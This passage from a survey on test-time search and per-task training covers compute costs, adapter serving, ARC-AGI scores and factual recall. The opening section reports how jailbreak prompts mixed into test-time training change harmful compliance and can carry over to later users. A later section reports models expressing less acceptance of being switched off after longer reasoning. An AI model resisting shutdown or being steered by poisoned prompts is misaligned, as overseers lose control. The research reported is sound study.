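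| Model | Compliance, mathematics only | Compliance, jailbreaks mixed in | AMC after training, mathematics only | AMC after training, jailbreaks mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40% → 34% | 41% → 3% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36% → 38% | 36% → 2% | 37.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20% → 19% | 6% → 1% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% → 5% | 35% → 16% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
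| Llama-3-8B | 4% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |

All five models refused more often, because TTRL rewards whatever answer is most common and refusals were already common. Training could also increase compliance. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 82% of the prompts in another set before training on such prompts and 94% afterward. This increase is less certain than the drops in compliance in the table because the measurements are noisy. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, starts at 20% in one column and 6% in the other.

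TTRL reinforces refusals more easily than harmful answers. It takes the end of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they win the vote easily. Harmful responses end in many different ways, which splits their votes.

Mixing jailbreaks into the training made the models more cautious, but every model did worse on AMC than after training on mathematics alone, even though Khattar and colleagues trained for longer so that each model saw as many AMC questions. Llama-3.2-1B ended up below its untrained score of 6.2%. It often answered AMC questions with a stock sentence saying that the problem was a classic and the answer was 0.

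When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks, all three models they tested also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, probably because the training rewarded following instructions in general. Harmful compliance increased more when an attacker combined a jailbreak and a mathematics question in one prompt. Simple filters on the training prompts were not enough to prevent these effects.

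TTRL keeps its updated weights from one question to the next, so a bad prompt can affect later users. Discarding the adapter after each task would confine the damage to that task. The system would still be vulnerable to a prompt that mixes a harmful request with a legitimate one, because the adapter would train on both before the model answered.

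## What search and per-task training cost to run

A system that discards its adapter after each task has to train again for the next one. A search requires no training, but it writes dozens of solutions and returns only one or two. Counting the arithmetic operations each method needs for the same task helps to compare them.

### Operations for one puzzle

An ARC puzzle with three demonstration pairs and one test input has seven grids in its prompt. If each grid takes 250 tokens, which is about right for 15 by 15 cells at one token per cell, the prompt is 1,750 tokens and the answer is another 250. Wei and colleagues use a rule of two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations per token. A direct answer therefore takes 2,000 × 8 billion = 16 trillion operations.

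For a search, Wei and colleagues' formula becomes

operations ≈ 2 × P_model × (L + N × g) + 2 × P_verifier × T_verifier + cost of running any checks

Suppose a tree search has a prompt of L = 1,750 tokens and runs N = 32 rollouts. On average, each rollout starts from a partial solution of 200 tokens and adds g = 600 new ones. The model processes L + Ng = 1,750 + 32 × 600 = 20,950 tokens. A verifier of the same size that reads everything once processes another 20,950, for a total of 41,900 tokens, or 335 trillion operations. A search that writes programs and checks them by running them on the demonstration pairs avoids nearly all of the verifier's computation.

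The formula counts the prompt only once because the software can store the model's work on it. As a language model reads a text, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, the keys and values, and consults them when it processes later tokens. According to *SARP* (2026), these lists depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so all the branches of a search tree can share the stored lists for their common beginning. A program that doesn't reuse them adds

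extra operations ≈ 2 × P_model × ((N − 1) × L + N × d)

where d is the average length of the partial solution. In the example, that is 60,650 more tokens for the model, and as many again if the verifier also starts from scratch each time. The total rises to 163,200 tokens, nearly four times as many.

In test-time training, each gradient step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much work, to compute the gradient:

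operations ≈ 3 × 2 × P_model × (steps × items per step × tokens per item) + 2 × P_model × A × (L + answer length)

A is the number of answers the adapted model writes. A practice task built from the puzzle's three pairs contains six grids, or 1,500 tokens. The ARChitects train for 64 steps with one item per step, which is 96,000 training tokens and takes as much compute as reading 288,000. Answering 16 augmented versions of the puzzle adds the equivalent of reading another 32,000. Akyürek and colleagues train for 240 steps with two items per step, which takes as much compute as reading 2.16 million tokens before the model answers.

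| Method | Tokens processed, with training tokens counted three times | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 2,000 | 16 |
| Search with reuse | 41,900 | 335 |
| Search without reuse | 163,200 | 1,306 |
| 64 training steps, 16 answers | 320,000 | 2,560 |
| 240 training steps, 16 answers | 2,192,000 | 17,536 |

By this count, the lighter training run uses nearly eight times as much compute as the search with reuse. With the compute used for that search, the same model could write a single chain of thought of about 40,000 tokens.

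The factor of three is probably too high for an adapter. About half of a normal backward pass goes into computing weight gradients, and the frozen weights don't need any, so the true factor is closer to two. Generating answers can also take more compute than the training. After per-task training, the system in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* generated around 180 candidate outputs per task. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 360,000 tokens and take more compute than the 64 training steps.

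### What reuse saves and what verifiers add

Reusing a stored prefix saves less time than the operation counts suggest, because a model processes a prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. When eight branches of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shared one stored prefix, *RKSC* (2026) measured no speedup at 128 or 256 tokens, a speedup of 1.13 times at 512 tokens, and 1.45 times at 1,024.

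The saving in memory is much larger. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how many requests of 4,096 tokens fit alongside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia L4, the processor used in the ARC competition. Without sharing, at most 15 fit. If 90% of every prompt is the same and the server stores that part once, up to 139 fit. Both numbers are upper bounds because they leave out the server's own overhead. A search with many branches benefits in the same way, since its branches share text. *Saffron-1* (2025) stores the keys and values for a tree search in a trie, which splits wherever two texts diverge and so has the same shape as the search.

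A verifier can easily use more compute than the model it checks. *GPRM* (2026) describes a process reward model that judges each step using the steps that follow it. Its 4-billion-parameter version used about 163,000 tokens to check eight solutions to a problem, while eight solutions of 600 tokens each would contain only 4,800. The count rose to 262,000 when the same verifier guided a search with eight candidates, probably because the later steps didn't exist yet and the system had to write them. The guided search averaged 55.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for best-of-8. Wei and colleagues advise using 20% to 30% of the compute for evaluation, and this verifier seems to use far more than that.

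### Total compute and waiting time

Suppose the 4-billion-parameter model writes 100 tokens per second in each stream. If 32 independent samples of 800 tokens run at the same time, they all finish in 8 seconds. The 32 rollouts of the tree search take 6 seconds each, but each rollout needs the scores of the earlier ones to choose its branch, so they run one after another and take 192 seconds, plus the time for the verifier. Running eight at a time cuts this to 24 seconds, but those eight choose their branches without one another's scores, so the search becomes more like repeated sampling. Beam search is in between, because it extends all its partial solutions together and waits only at the end of each step.

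Gradient steps also have to run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the last one produced, but within a step the model processes all 1,500 tokens at once. One step in the example takes 36 trillion operations, so a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second finishes it in about 0.2 seconds and all 64 steps in about 12 seconds. Writing the 16 answers in parallel adds 2.5 seconds. Training takes nearly eight times as many operations as the sequential tree search but less than a tenth of the time.

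A tree search is inefficient to run alone. By the same arithmetic, one stream at 100 tokens per second uses 0.8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of what this processor can do. The rest of its capacity is idle unless other streams use it.

The ARC competition rules limit total time, so a system can work on many puzzles at once and doesn't have to finish any one of them quickly. Twelve hours on four L4 processors is 48 processor-hours, or 12 minutes of one processor for each of the 240 hidden tasks. Nguyen and Trinh got about 490 tokens per second from the four processors combined. A sequential method is much less attractive when someone is waiting for a reply. CompressARC takes 20 minutes per puzzle, which is acceptable in an experiment but too long for a chat.

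### Adapters on a shared server

A commercial server keeps its processors busy by batching, or combining many users' requests into one large matrix multiplication, which works because the users share the same weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that if every user has a different adapter, the server can still batch the multiplication by the frozen weights, but it can't include the adapters in that multiplication.

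Early servers ran a separate computation for each request's adapter, which left the processor underused, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). A later system, Punica, combines different adapters in one specialised operation. Another, S-LoRA, keeps most adapters in main memory and copies only the active ones to the graphics processor.

Serving an adapter still adds measurable overhead. *EpiLoRA* (2026) compared serving systems on Nvidia's H100 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a single adapter. The adapter added 2.9 to 3.0 milliseconds per token in SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, 1.9 in vLLM, and 0.4 in EpiLoRA. Even EpiLoRA was 9% to 14% slower than using no adapter. At vLLM's 1.9 milliseconds per token, a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 19 seconds longer.

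Serving more adapters slows the system further. *LoRazor* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with requests spread evenly over 128 adapters. vLLM levelled off at about 51 requests per second, while LoRazor, which skips some of the adapter computation, sustained 125. In *LoRAForge* (2026), one device served two models and 85 adapters, and the standard software loaded an adapter about 840 times in a run. Compressing the adapters so they all fitted in memory removed these loads and raised throughput by a factor of 1.59 on an AMD processor and 1.92 on an Nvidia one.

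These tests put less load on the server than test-time training would, because each of their adapters serves many requests. Test-time training makes a new adapter for each task, so the server can't already have it in memory or compress it in advance. The rank-128 adapters that Akyürek and colleagues used are also fairly large. At that rank, the adapter for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about a million numbers. If it covers 200 such matrices, it takes up 420 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Adapters for fifty users would take up 21 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an L4 GPU.

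Loading an adapter also takes time, a mean of 4.4 seconds in one commercial image-generation service, according to *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026). The service hid most of this delay by loading adapters during the early stages of its pipeline. Training an adapter on the machine that uses it can avoid the loading, but the training then competes with other users' requests for that machine.

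*Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) measured this trade-off by updating an adapter after each of six short responses. With one machine for serving and another for training, the sequence took 114 seconds and occupied 229 processor-seconds, because each machine had to wait for the other. A single machine that reused intermediate results from writing the responses took 77 seconds, 45 for the updates and 32 for the responses. This reuse could help methods that train on the model's own attempts, but not methods that train on practice tasks made from demonstration pairs, because the model hasn't processed those tasks yet.

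The server also has to store keys and values separately for each adapter, because each adapter changes the ones the model computes. *SARP* cites a finding that 95.7% of the input tokens in recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, reused stored computation. If such an agent trained a new adapter in the middle of a session, it would have to process the whole history again. Separate storage also removes the memory saving from a shared prompt, since each adapter needs its own copy.

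Discarding adapters is comparatively easy. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) reviews the public documentation of the main serving programs as of 23 November 2026. vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while running and limit how many stay in memory, while KServe loads only the adapters listed when the service starts. By default, vLLM evicts the adapter that has gone unused for longest. A per-task system is better off unloading each adapter as soon as its task ends, because nobody will need it again. It can also train less often. Acikgoz and colleagues update the weights only for requests where model uncertainty is high, so all other requests can share the original model.

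None of this is a problem in a competition, where one team controls the whole machine. All 16 augmented versions of a puzzle use the same adapter, so the team can batch them together.

### Published costs and scores

ARC Prize and the developers of ARC systems have published enough figures to compare search, per-task training and single runs. The o3-preview figures come from ARC Prize, and the Poetiq and NVARC figures come from Chollet and colleagues. Poetiq's system is a refinement loop around a commercial model, NVARC's trains on each puzzle, and Frieder's runs several coding agents. GPT-5.6 Luna is an OpenAI reasoning model, and *BDH-CQ* (2026) quotes its result at the low setting from ARC Prize's data.

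| System | Date | Test set | Score | Cost per task | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 75.7% | $26 | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, training on public ARC tasks |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 | The same |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 54% | $31 | All training of Gemini |
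| NVARC | November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 private | 24.03% | $0.20 | Pretraining, synthetic puzzles, fine-tuning before the run |
| Frieder | December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 87.22% | At most 12 minutes of one L4 | Pretraining, compression, distillation, reinforcement learning |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low setting | July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 34.2% | $0.04 | All training of the model |

GPT-5.6 Luna has a published cost per task, though it isn't OpenAI's newest model. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a total cost of $26,000, on interactive games that each take many model calls.

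The scores come from different puzzles, so 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 are far from equal achievements. The o3-preview and GPT-5.6 Luna rows share a test set, as do the Poetiq and Frieder rows, but GPT-5.6 Luna's result came 19 months after o3-preview's, and Frieder's came about a year after Poetiq's. The cost column also mixes commercial prices, which include the provider's margin and may recover some of the cost of training the model, with competition figures, which cover only the hardware for the run.

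The $0.20 for NVARC seems to be an allowance rather than a measured cost. Chollet and colleagues' results page lists the same $0.20 for all five prize-winning teams of 2025. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 per task, but spread over the 240 hidden tasks of one run it would be $0.21 per task. At that rate, Frieder's system would cost about the same as NVARC's, so little of the difference in their scores comes from spending at test time, and much of it comes from a much larger base model and a year of progress.

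Cost comparisons can go out of date quickly because prices change. *BDH-CQ* calculates its system's cost from hardware time, at $0.0007 per task, and reports that the system is 57 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, and at the new price the advantage is about 11 times. ARC Prize's table for o3-preview mixes two prices. It lists $66,772 for the 6-sample run on the 400 public tasks, which used 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. The other three runs work out at $80 per million. At that price, the 6-sample run would cost about $22 per task, not the $167 in the table.

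The same system can also cost twice as much per task in one run as in another. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a search system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task and 76.11% on the public ones at $19.69. The paper attributes the difference in cost to unreliable connections to the model provider, since 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed in the public run and the failure rate was probably no lower in the semi-private run. That explains the gap only if the provider charged for many of the failed calls, and providers normally don't charge for calls they refuse outright.

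Better models lower the price of a given score even when the surrounding software stays much the same. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman's 2024 system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 per task, and that the 2025 version scored 79.6% at $8.42. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task.

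Every row leaves out the training that came before the test, which favours systems that did most of their training in advance. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) gives the example of VARC, a model that treats the grids as pictures and pretrains on hundreds of thousands of generated examples before its per-task training. The price in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* includes all the training. He trained a small model from scratch for 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card, using the public training puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles. Divided by the 400 public evaluation tasks, 67 cents is less than a fifth of a cent per task. But this price depends on having 400 puzzles at once, because someone with a single new puzzle would still have to pay for most of the training run.

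### Reporting compute with scores

Wei and colleagues propose a standard way to report these costs, the Standardized Compute-Reporting Protocol. For each method, a paper would list four quantities separately:

- the compute for the model that writes solutions
- the compute for the verifier that scores them
- the cost of checks such as running code
- the waiting time

The protocol doesn't rank methods, and it encourages papers to plot accuracy against operations or report tokens per solved problem. For example, o3-preview used about 440,000 tokens per solved task with 6 samples and about 65 million with 1,024. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra task. By the same calculation, Poetiq's loop cost about $130 for each extra task.

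The proposal's formula has no term for gradient steps, so a paper on test-time training would have to add one. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the token count includes text that the software reads from storage. In the puzzle example, that choice changes the reported cost of the same search by a factor of nearly four.

ARC Prize made efficiency a required metric in its o3-preview report, and its leaderboard now plots each system's score against its cost per task. A line connects each reasoning model's settings to show how much each increase in reasoning adds. The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which excludes the larger o3-preview run, at $456,000.

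Each point on such a plot still depends on the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high, and worked more efficiently, when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Cost per task therefore depends on the model, the software and prices at the time.

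## Which tasks gain over single-pass generation

Whether extra compute is worthwhile depends mostly on the task. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues proposed that current AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of work, without any new science, if the model's training data covers the knowledge the work needs and the work gives feedback that the system can verify. Their examples were ARC-AGI-2, the gold-medal results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the 2025 ICPC, a programming contest for university teams.

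A task can meet the conditions for automation without gaining anything from search or per-task training. If a model already solves 96% of the problems in a single pass, no method can add more than four percentage points. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, any one sample is almost certain to be wrong, and more samples hardly help. The largest gains should come on problems that a model can solve but usually doesn't at the first attempt, provided that there is a way to recognise correct solutions.

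Wei and colleagues similarly recommend tree search where a program can reliably check the finished answer, as in mathematics and programming. For mathematics, this advice applies better to benchmarks than to real use, because a program can compare a number with an answer key, but someone with a new problem has no key and must rely on agreement among samples or on a trained verifier.

### Gains by kind of task

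The table lists results from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections, plus one on factual recall. The gain is the percentage-point difference between the baseline and the same model with extra compute.

| Kind of task | What guides the method | Baseline | With extra compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (R1, AIME 2024) | Agreement among answers | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |
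| Competition mathematics (Qwen3-32B, hard MATH problems) | Trained step verifier | 73.1% | 79.8% | 6.7 |
| Code repair (GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified) | Language-model judges | 67.0% | 76.4% | 9.4 |
| Rule finding by program search (Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop, ARC-AGI-2) | Running code on the example pairs | 31% | 54% | 23 |
| Rule finding by per-task training and voting (the ARChitects, ARC-AGI-1) | Training on the example pairs | 18.3% | 71.6% | 53.3 |
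| Choosing a software tool (average of four benchmarks) | The model's own uncertainty | – | – | 5.5 |
| Factual recall (GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA) | Agreement among answers | – | – | about 1 |

Rule finding gains by far the most, probably because the example pairs give the model new information about the task. In the other rows, the system mostly makes better use of what the model already knows. The 53-point gain comes from a small model on an easier benchmark, so it doesn't show that per-task training is better than program search.

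Even with example pairs, the model needs some relevant knowledge. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on families of ARC-like puzzles in more than 1,000 runs. When the models wrote a Python function for the rule, they solved some puzzles that they had failed by writing the output grid directly. But accuracy fell sharply when only the size of the grids changed, which shows that the models had learned something narrower than the rule.

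Coding tasks gain most when a program can measure how good a solution is, not just whether it passes. On the matrix-code problem, TTT-Discover's solution ran more than four times as fast as the best of 25,600 independent attempts. On ordinary competitive programming, AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling by only one to three points.

Formal proof has the best verifier of all, but the gain is harder to quantify. AlphaProof searched and trained for up to three days on the 2024 Olympiad problems, and Google DeepMind didn't report how the same model did with a single attempt per problem. A single attempt would probably have solved none, given how long the successful searches ran.

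Gains on multi-step agent tasks are mixed. Tree search has to return to earlier states, which is easy in a simulated game but often impossible after an agent has sent an email or changed a database. Repeated sampling has the same problem unless each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment, as with the coding agents in Frieder's system.

The case for test-time search is weakest for open-ended writing, because voting can't be used to compare essays and language-model judges are unreliable. Wei and colleagues' practical guide recommends search settings for mathematics, code, retrieval and agents, but none for writing. A writer may still prefer the best of several drafts, but a person then has to act as the verifier by choosing it.

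### Factual recall

Factual questions directly test the knowledge condition. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of questions with no access to the internet or documents. One set, SimpleQA, contains questions about single facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. Another, FRAMES, contains questions that often combine facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure.

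In one study, making models reason for longer did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them, whether through a higher effort setting, a larger token budget, or adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved more, but largely because the smallest budgets had cut off their reasoning before it was complete.

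Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. For example, a model that attempted 40 of 100 questions and got 20 right would make 20 errors. If longer reasoning led it to attempt 70 and get 21 right, it would make 49 errors, even though its accuracy over all 100 questions would rise by one point.

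Zhao and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see how this happens. In one case, the model first guessed that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort.

Majority voting improved accuracy only slightly. With o3-mini, 15 votes gave the same accuracy as one. GPT-5 mini gained about a point on SimpleQA from five votes and nothing after that, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points from 15. Voting also reduced the rate of wrong answers for every model tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. This was mostly because "I don't know" won more often, so voting is useful when no answer is better than a wrong one.

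There is a mathematical reason to expect the limit on accuracy. If a fact has m equally likely answers and the model's weights contain I bits of information about the right one, then however many times a system queries the model,

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a stranger's birthday, m = 365 and log₂ m ≈ 8.5. If the model learned nothing about that person, I = 0 and its error rate must be at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but it holds for any number of samples. It should also hold after training on the model's own unscored attempts, because they come from the same weights. It doesn't cover training on solved examples or documents, which add new information.

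None of this means that reasoning is useless for facts. Zhao and colleagues also compared models with reasoning off, or at its minimum, and with a modest amount:

| Model | SimpleQA, little or no reasoning | SimpleQA, modest reasoning | FRAMES, little or no reasoning | FRAMES, modest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
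| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |

GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with fewer than 500 reasoning tokens. Some of its gain on FRAMES comes from attempting more questions, because without reasoning it declined to answer 75% of them. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on questions about single facts, probably because a model that small never stored those facts.

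*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons a little reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact. The extra tokens give the model more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. It distinguishes recall from inference, in which a model could work out an answer it hasn't stored. For example, a model could arrive at the Boardwalk club from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the club, also in Manchester, hosted emerging bands.

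Models may gain a little more from reasoning better about facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised recall by 1.1 points on one set of questions and 1.3 on another. The same instruction didn't help the tested models on MATH, perhaps because they had already been trained to reason well there. These gains come within one chain of thought, so they improve single-pass generation and aren't evidence that search helps.

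A model that lacks a fact should look it up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions from BrowseComp-Plus. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. So a system can get the knowledge it lacks at test time, and extra compute then becomes useful.

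### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

On some tasks, more reasoning makes a model worse even though it has all the knowledge it needs. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases and tested nine reasoning models on them in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

The simplest task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statistics or Python code added to the prompt. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. As its reasoning grew longer, accuracy fell to 85–90% with the statistics and to about 80% with the code. In longer responses, it tended to identify the simple answer and then return to the distracting material. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the distractions, and its accuracy improved with longer reasoning on the version with code.

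o3 had more trouble when the question resembled a famous puzzle. One question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. Adding more distractions raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Putting 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt largely removed the problem, which suggests that a few examples can help more than much longer reasoning.

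*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* varied the length of reasoning in two ways, and the method affects how far to trust each result. One set-up asked for a particular budget. The other let the model choose the length, sampled five responses per question, and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. An objection in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, so length needn't cause the errors.

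This objection applies strongly to the second set-up, in which the model chose its own length. It weakens the most dramatic result, R1's fall from 70% to 30% on questions with five distracting statements, because that drop appeared only there. It also weakens the results on logic-grid puzzles, where accuracy fell most consistently in this set-up. It applies much less to Opus 4's drop on the counting questions, which also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

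Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning may affect safety. When asked how it felt about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed acceptance in 60% of its answers with short reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76% with longer reasoning. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

These tests were specially built, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned. All nine models date from 2025, so the drops may differ in size for current models. The general pattern has continued. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps less at high budgets and that models sometimes abandon a correct answer.

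Raising the effort setting had a small, mostly positive effect for a newer model on a different test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model solved more of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at maximum effort than at high effort, although it missed a few that it solved at high effort. On the semi-private tasks, it scored 90.4% at maximum effort and 88.3% at high effort.

### How the ARC-AGI-2 baseline moved

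In late 2025, ordinary reasoning models needed help from outside software to solve half of ARC-AGI-2. A year later, they solved nearly all of it without help. The scores below are on the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize supplies those from 2026:

| Date | System | Outside software | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None | 31% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 37.6% |
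| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Program search and checking | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | None | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | None | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | None | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | None | 95.8% |

"None" here means the setup in ARC Prize's testing policy. The model receives the task and returns a grid, with no code execution, web search or agent software, and ARC Prize reports one run without averaging. A developer could still be running several chains of thought internally, because ARC Prize controls only its own side of the connection. ARC Prize also accepts that some semi-private tasks may have leaked over time, because it has to send them to the developers' servers.

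The gain available from outside search has therefore shrunk from more than 60 points to about four points (five tasks out of 120). The benchmark still gives exact feedback on the example pairs, but the models' training now covers the kind of reasoning the puzzles need, whether through general progress or practice on similar puzzles.

Search and per-task training still matter for weaker models and restricted hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% without either, and ARC Prize lists several other open models below 70%. In the 2026 competition, where entries had to run offline on four modest processors, the best systems passed 85%.

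Scores in mathematics have risen in the same way. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. GPT-5.5 later solved about 75%, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, solved 88%. No search method in the earlier sections added close to 78 points to a model's score in competition mathematics. A gain measured on last year's model is therefore a poor estimate of the gain on this year's model.

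### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 shows that the baseline also depends on how the test software handles a model. Its tasks are small games with no instructions, so a model has to try moves, work out the rules and the goal, and win. The score compares the model's number of moves with the number people need. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

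In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and its moves back to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
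| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. Higher effort helped a great deal under the standard harness, probably because the model had to work out the game again at each move. With the adapter, it made almost no difference to the score. Higher-effort runs also cost less because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

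OpenAI found that changing two settings in the official harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

Neither change is test-time search or test-time training, because the weights stay fixed, nothing scores alternative moves, and the model plays each game once. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the software. The adapter stops the test from erasing the model's own work, so 62.7% understates what the model can do in one continuous run. Anyone measuring the gain from search should first check that the baseline isn't losing points this way.

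Some harnesses do add outside help. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet suggests excluding software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's results page lists the November scores, 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. These scores probably come from adapters, since the same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

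### Choosing a method

A sensible first step is to run the best available model once, with its reasoning intact and any tools it needs, and see how often it fails. Extra methods are worth considering only for the remaining failures. The table matches task features to methods and gives the main evidence for each row.

| Features of the task | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is usually right already | Single-pass generation | GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which leaves at most 4.2 points to gain |
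| The answer is a fact the model may not know | Single-pass generation with a search tool | Zhao and colleagues found no consistent gain from longer reasoning without a tool, and a rise from 41.2% to 53.0% with one |
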